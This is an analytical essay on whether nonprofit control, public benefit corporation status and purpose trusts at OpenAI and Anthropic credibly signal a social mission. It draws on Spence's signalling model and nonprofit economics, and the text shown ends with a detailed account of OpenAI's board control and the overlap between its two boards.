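# Whether nonprofit-controlled AI labs can credibly signal a social mission to investors and the public

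## What a nonprofit-controlled AI company is and whom it must convince

A nonprofit-controlled AI company is a business that sells shares to investors while a charity keeps the power to choose its directors. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the main example. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is not controlled by a charity, but a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of its board. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, by the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), traces both designs to the worry that a developer focused only on profit will make unsafe choices whenever they bring in more money.

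The companies also offer these designs to outsiders as a reason for trust. When OpenAI completed its latest restructuring, its chair, Bret Taylor (2025), called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" in *Built to benefit everyone*. Outsiders cannot check such a claim by inspecting anyone's motives, and a company that cared only about money could make the same claim. Outsiders want to know whether they are dealing with a mission-driven lab, which would give up some profit for its stated purpose, or a profit-driven lab, which would not. This distinction is a simplification, since real companies mix the two motives.

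### The legal forms

A nonprofit corporation has directors but no shareholders. In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. A nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes instead, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains. A nonprofit AI lab has no stock, so an investor who dislikes its caution cannot buy control and replace the board.

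That protection also limits how a nonprofit can raise money. A nonprofit may not pay its earnings to the people who control it and must put any surplus back into its work. Economists call this ban on distributing profits the nondistribution constraint. It rules out equity investors, and AI research is expensive. According to OpenAI (2024), donors gave it $137 million in cash, along with computing credits. By 2019 its leaders thought they would need about $10 billion, around seventy times the cash donations, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

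A charitable purpose is the aim that a nonprofit writes into its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with a state. Rose Chan Loui, writing in ProMarket, describes it as a binding commitment to the public. To redirect assets already devoted to one purpose, a charity needs a court's permission and must show that the purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. An AI company controlled by a charity therefore can't move its existing assets to a new mission just by announcing one.

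How much this protects depends on how one reads the purpose. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research". When the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control, it appeared to argue that the nonprofit's activities would change but its purpose would not, since a rich foundation making grants would still benefit humanity. Chan Loui found that argument plausible for a charity with general aims but not for this one, whose main activity was overseeing how the company developed AGI. The wording of the purpose has also changed. *Amoral Drift* quotes a version in which the corporation would seek to "open source" its technology; in the later version that Chan Loui quotes, it would seek to "distribute" it.

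A for-profit subsidiary is a company that the nonprofit controls but that, unlike its parent, can sell equity and pay a return on it. The ban on distributing profits still applies to the parent but not to the subsidiary. OpenAI's subsidiary raised more than $100 million in its first round in 2019 and then $1 billion from Microsoft. Most of the staff moved into the subsidiary and received equity, which gave researchers a financial interest that a pure nonprofit could not have offered.

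A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The directors of an AI company that is a PBC can hold back a profitable model on safety grounds and cite the charter to defend the decision, but nobody outside the company gains the power to make them do so. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2023 account of its own governance that the form permits directors to weigh the public interest without making them accountable to the public. McDonnell and Rozenshtein are harsher, arguing that a company can use the public benefit as a pretext and that little in the form would hinder it. PBC status is also common. In a letter that OpenAI (2025) published, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the standard for-profit structure among labs trying to build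 AGI. Because most competitors could easily adopt the form, it does little to distinguish one of them from the others.

A purpose trust serves an aim. Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries, so its founders must name someone else to enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), outside lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company and certain groups of its stockholders can enforce it. Members of the public who think the trustees have neglected humanity's interests do not have this power.

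### OpenAI's structure since 2015

OpenAI has used most of these forms in turn.

- December 2015: OpenAI starts as a nonprofit research company. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its goal as helping humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".
- March 2019: The nonprofit creates a "capped-profit" subsidiary under its own board's control. Investors and employees can earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and anything above it belongs to the nonprofit, as OpenAI (2019) explained.
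- December 2024: The board sets out a plan to turn the subsidiary into a PBC that would run the business. The nonprofit would hold shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.
- May 2025: The board changes course after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit will keep control, and ordinary stock will replace the capped returns.
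- October 2025: The restructuring closes. The nonprofit takes the name OpenAI Foundation and the business becomes OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. It held 26% of the equity at closing, worth about $130 billion.
- June 2026: OpenAI submits a confidential filing for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange. It had made no final decision on timing, as Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported.

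OpenAI's IPO has not yet happened. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company had delayed the offering to the first half of 2027. Four days later, NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) reported that the company had still not set a date.

OpenAI's nonprofit has held formal control at every stage, but the December 2024 plan makes it hard to take this as a sign of steady commitment. The board was prepared to give up the nonprofit's control, and by its own account it reversed the decision after hearing from civic leaders and two state attorneys general. Control kept under outside pressure may still protect the public, but it is weaker evidence of what the company's leaders would have chosen on their own.

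### Anthropic as the comparison

Anthropic took a different route to a similar structure. It is a PBC, and its charter defines its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity. Its founders thought PBC status alone was too weak, so they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust's shares carry no right to profits, whereas the OpenAI Foundation grows richer as OpenAI does and can spend the money on charity. The independence of the trust's power is open to argument. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees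 together to overrule the trust. Anthropic completed its own IPO in November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record according to NTV, so its structure now has to satisfy stock-market investors as well as private ones.

### Three audiences

A lab that people believe is mission-driven can expect an advantage in hiring and possibly lighter regulation. OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that they hoped their goal and structure would matter most to "the best in the field", and former employees later said in a court filing, which Chan Loui cites, that the nonprofit committed itself to its purpose in order to attract and keep leading researchers. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that governments could loosen some testing requirements for developers with stronger governance, or give them preference in contracts, but warn that unusual structures might give regulators a false sense of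 security. A profit-driven lab would get the same benefits if people believed it was mission-driven, so it has a motive to imitate whatever its audiences find convincing.

Those audiences want different things. Investors want to know whether they will be paid, and in particular whether anyone can lawfully decide not to pay them. OpenAI's investment agreements advised early backers to regard their contributions "in the spirit of a donation", and the company was free to put all its cash into research without paying anything out.

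The public and its regulators want to know whether safety will come before profit when the two conflict. They are in a weaker position than investors, for a reason Anthropic gave when explaining its trust. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly and can bargain over terms, but people who would suffer from a dangerous AI system may have no contract with its developer, and so no way to demand compensation for the risk. They have to rely on the law or on the company's own restraint. Regulators can at least keep watching. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, promised to monitor the company's "ongoing adherence to its charitable mission". Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's plans, quoted those words with approval.

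Employees want to know whether their work serves the purpose they joined for. They can judge this better than the public because they see which projects get staff and computing power. But their interests are more mixed than the recruiting message suggests. *Amoral Drift* groups equity-paid employees with large commercial partners as "superstakeholders", parties not usually counted as investors who still gain from higher profits. On this view, a researcher who joined for the mission may come to share a shareholder's concerns after several years of accumulating stock.

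A fact that reassures the public can therefore alarm investors. In 2019 every investor and employee of OpenAI's new subsidiary had to sign an agreement that its duty to the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The warning appeared in a large box at the start of the paperwork. This term gave the public a strong reason for confidence, but it also gave investors a reason to put in less money or demand better terms. Five years later OpenAI explained that investors wanted to back it but needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In 2025 it moved to ordinary stock, which suited investors better but removed the limit on their earnings, which had been one of the public's reasons for confidence.

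Anthropic's share sale produced a similar split. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported that the company warned buyers its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if that reduced near-term shareholder value. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had already suggested that the company's duties as a public benefit corporation might cause some investors to discount the stock. The warning deserves only modest weight, though it may comfort readers worried about AI safety. Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and a profit-driven lab with the same legal form would have had good reason to include a similar warning.

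The effect can also run in the other direction. NTV reported that in December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told employees in a memo that the company would be publicly traded and face closer scrutiny of its business metrics, and that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months. Prospective shareholders would probably welcome that, but an employee who remembered the founding promise of research free from financial obligations might not.

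The audiences' interests usually conflict less visibly. Anthropic argues that public benefit and commercial success usually support each other, because safety research requires frontier models and frontier models require revenue. It expects its Long-Term Benefit Trust to matter mainly in extreme situations. If so, ordinary business decisions reveal little about a lab's mission, because a mission-driven lab and a profit-driven lab would make many of the same ones. Outsiders then have to judge the structure largely by what it would do in a conflict that may not have happened yet.

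Formal structure may also not decide much in such a conflict. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), the legal scholar Gad Weiss identifies three ways OpenAI and Anthropic departed from normal startup practice: who holds control, who receives the profits, and which legal entity the company uses. Weiss argues that people who supply money, computing power or expertise can often get their way whatever the documents provide, and that the unusual terms may drive away capital and talent.

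To test these claims, suppose an outsider already knows a lab's products, finances, competitors and public promises, and then learns exactly how its control, profits and legal duties are arranged. The outsider should revise their estimate of how likely the lab is to give up profit for safety if a profit-driven lab would have been unlikely to accept the same terms, or if the terms would restrain the company later even under managers who cared only about profit. Otherwise, the estimate should not change.

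## When adopting a structure reveals a company's motives

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) developed the standard economic model of when outsiders can learn about someone from a choice that takes time or money. In the model, employers cannot tell how productive an applicant is before hiring. Any applicant can claim to be a good worker, so an employer learns little from the claim. Education can be more informative because it takes time and money to get. Spence calls a feature that people can change a "signal" and one they cannot change, such as age, an "index". A lab's legal structure is a signal in this sense, since its founders choose it.

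### Spence's job-market model

In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Education does not make either group more productive, but an amount y of it costs the less productive workers y, counting effort as well as money, and costs the more productive workers only half of y. The employer believes that anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, is in the more productive group, and pays those people 2 and everyone else 1.

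Either kind of worker nets 1 without the education. A less productive worker who gets it nets 2 − y*, and so will skip it if y* is more than 1. A productive worker who gets it nets 2 − y*/2, and so will get it if y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. At 1.5, for instance, studying would net the less productive worker 0.5 and the productive worker 1.25. The employer's belief turns out to be correct, even though nobody learned anything useful at school.

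This works only because education costs less for the more productive workers. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer could not tell them apart. Spence calls it the critical assumption that a signal costs less for people who have the quality the employer wants. This difference in cost is necessary but not sufficient. If education came only in blocks of one unit or three, one unit would cost too little to deter the less productive workers, and three would cost too much to be worthwhile for the productive ones.

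Spence also describes stable outcomes in which everyone acquires the signal and the employer learns nothing from it. Suppose employers treat anyone without a degree as unproductive and anyone with one as average. If half of all workers are productive, degree holders earn 1.5 and others earn 1, so both groups will get a degree as long as it costs the less productive workers under 0.5. Public benefit corporation status may work this way among AI labs, where a lab might be judged badly for lacking it even though having it proves little.

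### The model applied to an AI lab

Here, a lab takes the place of the worker, and a binding structure such as nonprofit control takes the place of education. B is what the lab gains by convincing outsiders that it is mission-driven, for example through easier hiring or lighter regulation. Lp is the loss that the structure imposes on a profit-driven lab, and Lm is the loss it imposes on a mission-driven one. Lm should be smaller, because a mission-driven lab would have turned down some of the forbidden profit anyway. For example, it would lose little profit from a rule against releasing unsafe models if it would not have released them.

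A structure may not last. Let r be its reversibility, the chance that the company or its investors undo it after the company has gained from it. OpenAI's removal of its profit caps in 2025 is an example of such a reversal. The lab bears the loss only if the structure survives, which has probability 1 − r. Assume for now that the lab keeps B either way, as it would keep technology already built by researchers who had joined for the mission. The structure then separates the two kinds of lab when

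(1 − r) × Lm ≤ B < (1 − r) × Lp.

The first half of the condition means the mission-driven lab can afford the structure, and the second half means the profit-driven lab cannot. Illustrative values, in billions of dollars, are B = 10, Lp = 40 and Lm = 5.

| Reversibility (r) | Expected loss, profit-driven lab | Expected loss, mission-driven lab | Who adopts the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 5 | Only the mission-driven lab |
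| 0.5 | 20 | 2.5 | Only the mission-driven lab |
| 0.75 | 10 | 1.25 | Mission-driven lab adopts; profit-driven lab breaks even |
| 0.8 | 8 | 1 | Both |

The threshold is r = 1 − B/Lp = 0.75. When r is below it, adopting the structure reveals the lab's motive. At r = 0.8, a profit-driven lab expects to lose $8 billion and gain $10 billion, so it adopts the structure too, and outsiders learn nothing about its motive. The threshold falls as B, the reward for trust, rises. If B were $20 billion, a profit-driven lab would start to adopt the structure at r = 0.5.

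Lp is an expected value. For a structure that matters only in a crisis, it equals the chance of a crisis multiplied by the profit given up in one. A lab that saw a 10% chance of having to forgo $400 billion would put Lp at 40. If it thought the chance was 2%, Lp would be 8, and it would adopt even a completely irreversible structure for a gain of 10. This makes it harder to infer motives from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company expects to matter mainly in extreme situations. A profit-driven founder who thought such situations unlikely could have accepted the same trust at little expected loss.

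The chance that a structure is later undone can also differ between the two kinds of lab, because managers who care only about profit will try harder to escape a restriction than managers who agree with it. Suppose the profit-driven lab has an 80% chance of escaping and the mission-driven lab has only a 10% chance of undoing the structure. Their expected losses are then 8 and 4.5, and both adopt it. Outsiders should therefore ask how easily a determined profit-seeker could remove the structure, which they can't learn from the fact that sincere founders have left it alone.

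Some reversibility can be useful, though. Suppose a mission-driven lab needs so much capital that a permanent structure would cost it 15 and bring in only 10, so it can't afford to adopt one. At r = 0.5 its expected loss falls to 7.5 and it can adopt, while the profit-driven lab still expects to lose 20 and stays out. A power to amend the structure is therefore not proof of bad faith. A lab without any special structure may also be mission-driven, because the available structures may have been too expensive.

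The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the lab keeps B after a reversal. If outsiders could take back all of B, a profit-driven lab would keep the 10 only while it also bore the loss of 40, so it would not gain from imitation at any level of reversibility. If they could take back half, the lab's expected gain at r = 0.8 would be 6, less than its expected loss of 8, so it would not adopt the structure. Regulators can withdraw favourable treatment and employees can leave, but a lab that has used its reputation to build a leading model still has the model.

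AI labs also differ from Spence's job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. A few labs raise money and recruit continually, so a profit-driven one might respect an inconvenient structure for years to protect its next funding round. Its good behaviour would show that it valued its reputation, which is weaker evidence of a social mission than a sacrifice made when it no longer needed anyone's approval.

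### How far beliefs should move

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab is mission-driven, and then learns that it has adopted a demanding structure. Among 100 similar labs, 30 would be mission-driven; suppose all 30 adopt the structure. If all 70 profit-driven labs adopt it too, 30 of the 100 adopters are mission-driven, and the outsider's estimate should stay at 30%. If only one in five of the profit-driven labs adopts it, 30 of the 44 adopters are mission-driven, and the estimate should rise to about 68%.

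When profit-driven labs differ, for example in how likely they think a crisis is, only some of them imitate the structure. The share of adopters that are mission-driven also depends on how many mission-driven labs can adopt it. If 30 of 100 labs are mission-driven, and half of those and a fifth of the rest adopt the structure, 15 of the 29 adopters are mission-driven, or about 52%.

Nobody knows the true rate of imitation among AI labs, because there are too few labs to estimate it and their motives are disputed. In Spence's model, employers learn how productive their workers are after hiring them and correct their beliefs before the next round. But the public may not learn how a lab's structure performs until safety and profit seriously conflict, so a mistaken belief about the structure can persist until then.

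### Imitation and the audience

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to how AI developers show that their work is socially beneficial. The paper starts from a game in which one player sees whether a coin landed heads or tails and sends one of two messages, and the other player has to guess the result. Neither message has a meaning at first. A message comes to mean "heads" if the players use it that way consistently, and it loses that meaning if senders start using it for tails as well.

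Rosenstock concludes that a developer's stated commitment to ethics does not reveal its intent unless companies that make such commitments reliably behave ethically. The same is true of a governance structure, so nonprofit control is informative only if nonprofit-controlled labs behave differently from other labs.

Rosenstock lists "fakeability" as one consideration, meaning how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it is supposed to indicate. A lab can set up a trust with distinguished trustees but include a clause that lets its stockholders dissolve the trust. Someone who reads only the announcement may think r is close to 0, while someone who reads the legal documents may put it at 0.8. With the numbers above, the first reader would become certain that the lab was mission-driven, when the correct estimate was still 30%. An imitator therefore gains from making the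 structure look more permanent than it is, and complicated documents make this easier.

Audiences can make this worse by rewarding particular features. Rosenstock warns that once people know how others use a signal, they have a reason to produce it for its own sake. If investors or regulators gave credit for having an independent trust, labs would create trusts that did only the minimum needed to meet the definition. A signal can also mislead without anyone being dishonest. Founders may adopt a structure sincerely and later find that the company has outgrown it, while the public still interprets it the old way.

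The meaning of the structure also depends on who is interpreting it. Spence observed that education might be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because the difficulty of getting it may depend on one ability and not another. Nonprofit control might similarly be good evidence that a lab will share its wealth but poor evidence that it will delay a dangerous model, since a charity that receives a large share of the profits has its own reason to want them to grow. The same right to withhold profits that attracts a safety researcher can lead an investor to demand a lower share price, which makes the structure more expensive for both kinds of lab.

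### Signals and commitments

Nonprofit control could be both a signal, which gives outsiders evidence about a company's motives, and a commitment, which limits what the company can do later, whatever its motives are by then. A structure can also be one without being the other.

Suppose a lab with ordinary corporate governance holds back a finished model for a year because of safety concerns and loses billions of dollars in sales. Few profit-driven labs would do that, so outsiders learn something about its managers. But the delay doesn't bind those managers or their replacements, who could release the next model the day it was ready.

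If a government required every lab to have an independent board that could block releases, the boards might restrain the labs very effectively, but outsiders could not tell which labs would have accepted one voluntarily. The nonprofit's continuing control of OpenAI was also not entirely voluntary, since its board kept that control only after talks with two attorneys general.

A structure that is easy to reverse is a weaker signal because it is easier to imitate, and a weaker commitment because the restriction may be gone when the public needs it. A court order can strengthen the commitment without revealing anything about the company's motives. Whether the signal or the commitment matters more depends on how well people can specify the danger in advance. If everyone could agree on which models were too risky to release, a binding rule would be enough and motives would hardly matter. When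 the rules don't cover a case, managers have to use their judgment, so outsiders have good reason to care what those managers want.

Plerhoples (2015), in *Social Enterprise As Commitment*, proposes that companies that are neither charities nor ordinary corporations make commitments through internal governance. Benefit corporations and similar forms have neither a charity's ban on insiders profiting nor an ordinary corporation's duty to put shareholders first, so it is unclear who holds their managers accountable. Plerhoples recommends, among other things, a mission specific enough for people to assess and yearly public reports using standard measures.

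A mission needs to be specific for outsiders to tell whether a company is keeping to it. Suppose a maker of nutrition bars promises to donate one bar for every bar it sells. If it donates only one for every three, anyone with the figures can see that it broke its promise. Had it promised to "combat hunger," it could have made the same change without breaking that promise. A lab's promise to benefit humanity is similarly vague, so a profit-driven lab could make it at almost no risk. Even a specific promise is a weak commitment if the directors who made it can repeal it.

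### Why a selfish founder might choose a nonprofit

The classic explanation of nonprofit businesses comes from Henry Hansmann's 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. As *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) summarises it, markets work well when customers can compare products, agree on clear terms and check that they got what they paid for. Hansmann called it contract failure when customers can't do these things. Nursing-home residents, for example, may be too frail to judge their care or complain about it, and an insurer is often paying. A nonprofit's managers have less reason to cut corners than an owner who could keep the savings, because the ban on distributing profits stops them from pocketing the money. Hansmann accepted that nonprofits might be less efficient, but thought the reassurance they offer could outweigh the waste.

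AI safety looks like a case of contract failure, because users can see whether a chatbot answers their questions but not whether its developer tested it properly for dangerous behaviour. But there are two problems with applying Hansmann's theory here. In the theory, customers reward a trustworthy provider by paying it, whereas many of the people an unsafe model could harm buy nothing from its developer. And in a structure like OpenAI's, investors and staff in the subsidiary can still gain when it skimps on safety.

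Hwang and Lund also doubt that contract failure explains which businesses become nonprofits. Foundations own or control the car-parts supplier Mahle, the brewer Carlsberg and the furniture company IKEA, whose customers can easily judge the products. In *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they give the opposite example of dental practices, which are mostly for-profit even though patients find them hard to evaluate. They also doubt that people choosing a hospital give much thought to its nonprofit status. If a company's audience does not notice its legal form, the form does little to build trust, and the founders must have had other reasons for choosing it.

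Founders can have entirely selfish reasons for choosing nonprofit status. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs*, model it as a commitment in which founders give up the right to take profits in cash and can enjoy a surplus only as perks, such as better offices or shorter hours. Founders value perks less than cash, so they have less to gain by exploiting donors, customers or employees. Because those groups know this, they are willing to pay or give more at the start.

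A founder who cares nothing about a nursing home's residents can still gain more by making it a nonprofit, as a made-up example shows. Suppose customers who expect a for-profit home to cut corners will pay 100, and the poor care they expect costs 90 to provide. The founder keeps 10. Customers who trust a nonprofit will pay 130, and good care, with some waste, costs 95. That leaves a surplus of 35, which the founder can take only as perks worth half their cost. Those perks are worth 17.5 to the founder, compared with 10 from the for-profit.

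In a commentary for SIOE, a society for the study of institutions and organisations, the economist Patrick Warren writes that nonprofits arise when their weaker incentives to control costs do less damage than for-profits' stronger incentives to reduce quality in ways a contract cannot prevent. This condition concerns the company's market rather than the founder's character, so in Glaeser and Shleifer's basic case nonprofit status is a commitment but not a signal. The working-paper version adds a case in which some founders care about quality, which further weakens their incentives to cut corners. Glaeser and Shleifer find that nonprofit status can then also serve as a signal.

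Glaeser and Shleifer also show that unconditional donations would go to nonprofits rather than for-profit firms even without tax advantages. In 2015 OpenAI needed donors and researchers, and a nonprofit was well suited to attracting both. A sincere founder and a calculating one might both have chosen that form, so the choice is only modest evidence of motive.

Albert Choi's 2015 article on nonprofit status and repeat business, which Hwang and Lund cite, supports a similar conclusion. Customers can punish a provider that lets them down by staying away for a time. According to Choi, the ban on distributing profits shortens this punishment, which makes the nonprofit form attractive to profit-driven entrepreneurs. A shorter punishment is probably enough to deter a nonprofit from cheating because it gains less by doing so. If Choi is right, a profit-driven founder may choose the form to lose less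 business after a mistake.

Other economists have looked at the people a nonprofit attracts. *Thanks for nothing?* (Ghatak and Mueller, 2010) distinguishes contract-failure theories from a second group, associated with Patrick Francois, in which the nonprofit form is a commitment to workers. Employees who care about a cause may put in extra effort, but not if they expect the owner to turn it into profit. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak emphasise selection in their work on mission-driven organisations. When a mission can't be written into a contract, an organisation can choose managers who already care about it.

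A structure can influence behaviour by affecting who chooses to work at a lab, even if its legal restrictions are weak. A lab that limits its managers' pay may put off people who mainly want to be rich, and the managers who remain may protect the mission without a court or trustee telling them to. This effect is lost if managers can still earn as much as they would at an ordinary company, because the job then also appeals to people who mainly want to be rich.

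### Purpose and outside shareholders

Hwang and Lund offer a more optimistic theory, which they call purposeful enterprise. It starts from agency costs, the losses when managers run a business for their own benefit. Ordinary companies rely on shareholders to monitor managers and on stock-based pay to align managers' interests with shareholders'. Nonprofits have neither, yet many do well. Hwang and Lund argue that a clear purpose can replace shareholder monitoring because it helps managers settle difficult trade-offs, gives employees a reason to work hard, and gives staff and other stakeholders a standard to hold managers to.

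Their example of a purpose guiding managers is Patagonia, a clothing company that they classify as foundation-controlled and whose stated aim is to save the planet. It has expanded its repair and second-hand programmes even though it knew this would reduce sales of new clothes. On performance, they cite a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms, in which companies with a clear sense of purpose had better financial results. This suggests that purpose improves performance but does not prove it, since employees may find it easier to believe in the purpose of a company that is already well run.

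The benefits depend on employees believing that the purpose is authentic, and authenticity depends on the company sacrificing profit for it. Nonprofits have an advantage because they cannot distribute profits. A for-profit company has to show its sincerity in other ways. Zingerman's, a food company in Michigan, for example, closes several times a year to train its employees in running the business. Hwang and Lund oppose laws that would make every company state a purpose, partly because such laws would remove the signalling benefit for companies that state one voluntarily.

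This theory is in tension with Spence's model. If a convincing purpose makes staff work harder for less pay, it raises profits, so a profit-driven lab will want one too. The savings offset part of Lp, which makes imitation cheaper. Hwang and Lund would answer that employees respond only to a purpose they find authentic, so an imitator has to make real sacrifices to get the savings. This is plausible for employees, who see how a company makes decisions, but less reassuring for the public, who mainly see the sacrifices the company chooses to publicise. A profit-driven lab can make some small sacrifices with little loss of profit.

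Hwang and Lund themselves doubt that the theory fully applies to companies with outside shareholders. The food company Danone had adopted a French legal form that required it to set social and environmental goals. The company also gave double votes to shareholders who had held their stock for more than two years, and limited how many votes any one shareholder could cast. In 2021 a hedge fund with a small stake still campaigned successfully for the departure of Danone's chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, who had championed those goals. The legal form and the voting limits did not protect the executive most closely associated with the company's social mission. But the fund's complaint was partly about financial performance, so the episode does not prove that shareholders will always reject such a mission.

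When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let an independent board look after the company's social mission while Unilever controlled the finances and operations. The board sued Unilever in 2022 after Unilever refused its request to stop selling ice cream in Israel. The separate board kept people in place to defend the mission, but they had to go to court because they did not control the business.

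The foundation-owned companies are a better precedent for the labs. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, and Hershey, the American confectioner, both have outside shareholders, but a foundation or trust holds enough votes to control each company while owning a minority of its shares. The outside shareholders can complain or sell, but they cannot vote out the controlling owner. This suggests that a purpose can survive alongside outside investors as long as those investors cannot replace the people responsible for it.

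Hwang and Lund thought Anthropic's structure was weaker by that standard than the one its founders had left at OpenAI. They noted that Amazon and Google were large investors and that a supermajority of shareholders could rewrite the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Their account relies on reporting from 2024, before the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. The shareholders' power to rewrite the rules is still the more important point for the signalling model, because it directly affects r.

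Stock-based pay is a further obstacle. Hwang and Lund cite research suggesting that financial rewards can crowd out the wish to do a job well for its own sake, and they think nonprofits benefit from having fewer such rewards. OpenAI's subsidiary may have needed to give researchers equity to hire them, but doing so brought back the financial incentive that a sense of purpose was supposed to replace.

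## Who controls the board, on paper and under pressure

A governance structure can restrain a profit-driven lab only if someone can overrule the people running the business and is willing to do so when investors and staff object. At OpenAI the nonprofit's board holds that power, while at Anthropic the trust and the founders share it. Both arrangements give outside shareholders little say, but they offer less protection against insiders who change their minds about the mission.

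### OpenAI's chain of control

Control of OpenAI begins with the eleven directors of the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI names them on its website but doesn't explain who picks them. A charity has no shareholders to elect directors, so the sitting directors choose any new ones unless the bylaws give the job to someone else. The Foundation's board chooses the directors of OpenAI Group, and the Group's board can hire or dismiss the chief executive.

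The Foundation's power over the company's board comes from its Class N shares. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded their terms in the memorandum with OpenAI that allowed the restructuring to go ahead. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but the word "sole" in the memorandum applies only to the power to appoint, a distinction that Not For Private Gain (2026) kept in its September review of OpenAI's conduct. Under that wording, other stockholders might also be able to remove a director, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

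In an ordinary company, votes come with shares, so an owner who doesn't buy new shares loses influence each time the company issues them. The Foundation's Class N shares avoid this because their voting power doesn't depend on how much of the company it owns. Suppose OpenAI Group had 100 shares, of which the Foundation held 26, and sold 30 more to investors. The Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 20%, along with its claim on future profits, but it would still appoint every director. Microsoft couldn't appoint any directors, although it held roughly 27% of the company when the restructuring closed, slightly more than the Foundation.

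The company could get around this by creating new voting shares or rewriting its charter, so the agreement requires the Foundation's written approval for a list of changes. The attorney general must be given advance notice of some of them.

| Decision | The Foundation's role | Notice to the attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Change the company's stated mission | Must approve | At least 21 days |
| Sell the company or its material assets | Must approve | At least 21 days for a change of control |
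| Create other shares that vote on directors | Must approve, except for some Class B stock | At least 21 days if this ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint |
| Amend the charter or bylaws in a way that hurts Class N disproportionately | Must approve | At least 21 days if a charter amendment materially reduces Class N rights |
| Issue more Class N shares | Must approve | None specified |
| Change the corporate governance guidelines | Must approve | None specified |
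| Change the safety committee's authority | Decides | Advance notice, with no set period |

Every approval in the table comes from the same eleven people. The agreement also lets them give up the Class N shares altogether. Investors can't take control from the Foundation by buying stock, but the Foundation's directors could hand it over.

The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board has the most direct power over the models. It reviews how the whole organisation handles safety and security in developing and deploying them. It can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The agreement also called for a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. On those matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders'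 financial interests.

The committee's authority is clearest over releases, because the agreement explicitly mentions halting them. It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run or staff's internal use of an unreleased model. That would depend on whether stopping them counts under the agreement as an action relating to safety and security. This matters because a model can do damage before it is released.

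### The overlap between OpenAI's two boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review that critics of the company published in October 2026. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher. Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 met the attorney-general agreement's requirement for a second separate director about six weeks before the deadline. In December 2023, TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* listed Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, among the members of Anthropic's trust, so he also has experience with the rival design.

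The nine who sit on both boards are Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Vélez and Vince, who come from banking and finance, joined both in July 2026. A majority of the Foundation's board is six votes, so Kolter and Christiano would need four of the company's own directors to join them before the Foundation could overrule the company. The nine can win any vote without Kolter or Christiano.

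OpenAI describes everyone on the Foundation's board except Altman as independent. Under the agreement, an independent director of the company is someone outside its management who has no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who qualifies. Such a director can be independent of Altman and still be responsible for the company's commercial success. *OpenAI Report Card* also questions how independent some directors are, given their personal stakes in businesses that deal with OpenAI.

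The Foundation's main threat against a company board that neglects the mission is to replace it. But the same nine people sit on both boards, so carrying out that threat would mean directors voting to remove themselves. Less drastic steps have a similar problem. A director who approved a product launch for the company would have to decide, as a Foundation director, that the approval was a mistake.

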